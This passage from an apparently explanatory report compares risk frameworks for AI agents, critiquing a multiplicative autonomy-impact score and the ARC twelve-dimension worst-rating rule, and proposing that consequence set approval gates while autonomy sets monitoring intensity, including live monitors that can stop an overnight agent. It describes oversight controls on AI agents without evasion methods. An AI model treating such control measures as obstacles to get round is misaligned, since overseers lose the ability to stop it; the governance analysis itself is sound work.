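The formula can also count the same approver twice. The description of *I* = 10 specifies that no human confirms the action. An assessor could therefore lower the impact score because somebody approves the trades, then lower the autonomy score for the same reason.

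Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework on a simulated inventory of 17 agents. When they made the trading agent fail its test, the software correctly blocked the six agents that depended on the trading agent and left the other ten running. This shows that the blocking rule works as designed, but not that agents with higher scores cause more harm, because the researchers assigned the scores themselves and none of the agents did real work.

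#### Taking the worst of twelve ratings

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, avoid multiplication. They rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- **Independence and control:** autonomy, scope of decisions, control over other agents, and whether actions feed into further actions.
- **Power and damage:** authority to act, reach across systems, number of people affected, and reversibility.
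- **Data:** sensitivity, long-term memory, harm from combining data, and ways for data to leave.

An agent goes in the top tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or operates at Feng and colleagues' L5. This avoids the weakness of AURA's averages, which let a low score on one dimension hide a high score on another. The rule would also have worked well for the cybersecurity tests. Whatever anyone believed about the internet connection, the models' autonomy alone would have put them in the top tier, where the recommended controls include continuous monitoring.

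Many fairly harmless agents also end up in the top tier. The calculator agent would be there if it ran at L5, and so would an agent whose only high score was for long-term memory. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues rate, four are in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. If nearly every agent needs strict controls, a company may apply those controls carelessly.

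The framework also averages the twelve ratings, but the average never changes the result. An agent is low-risk only if every rating is 1, in which case the average is also 1. A single rating of 2 moves the agent to the middle tier, whatever the average is.

The worked examples show how easily assessors can misjudge an agent. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as carrying out purchases and payments, and their scale gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. But they give their typical transaction agent a 1 for authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. That puts it in the middle tier, alongside a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, whereas a 3 would put it in the top tier. Their examples place a system that only gives advice in the top tier because it may use sensitive data.

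Liu and colleagues say that these scores are illustrative and that people may interpret the scale differently. They don't report how often assessors agree, or whether agents in the top tier have more serious accidents. To test whether consequence captures risk better than autonomy, researchers would need to rate many working agents on both, then compare the agents' accident records. None of the studies here has done this, although Anthropic's million scored calls would be a good start if the company could link them to their outcomes.

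#### Using each where it works

A company can use consequence to decide which actions need approval and autonomy to decide how closely a person or system watches the agent between approvals, rather than combining the two into one score. The accounts-payable agent would then need approval for any payment above €10,000, however carefully people supervise the rest of its work. If it ran all night with nobody watching, it would also need a live monitor that could stop it, even if every payment that night was for €29.
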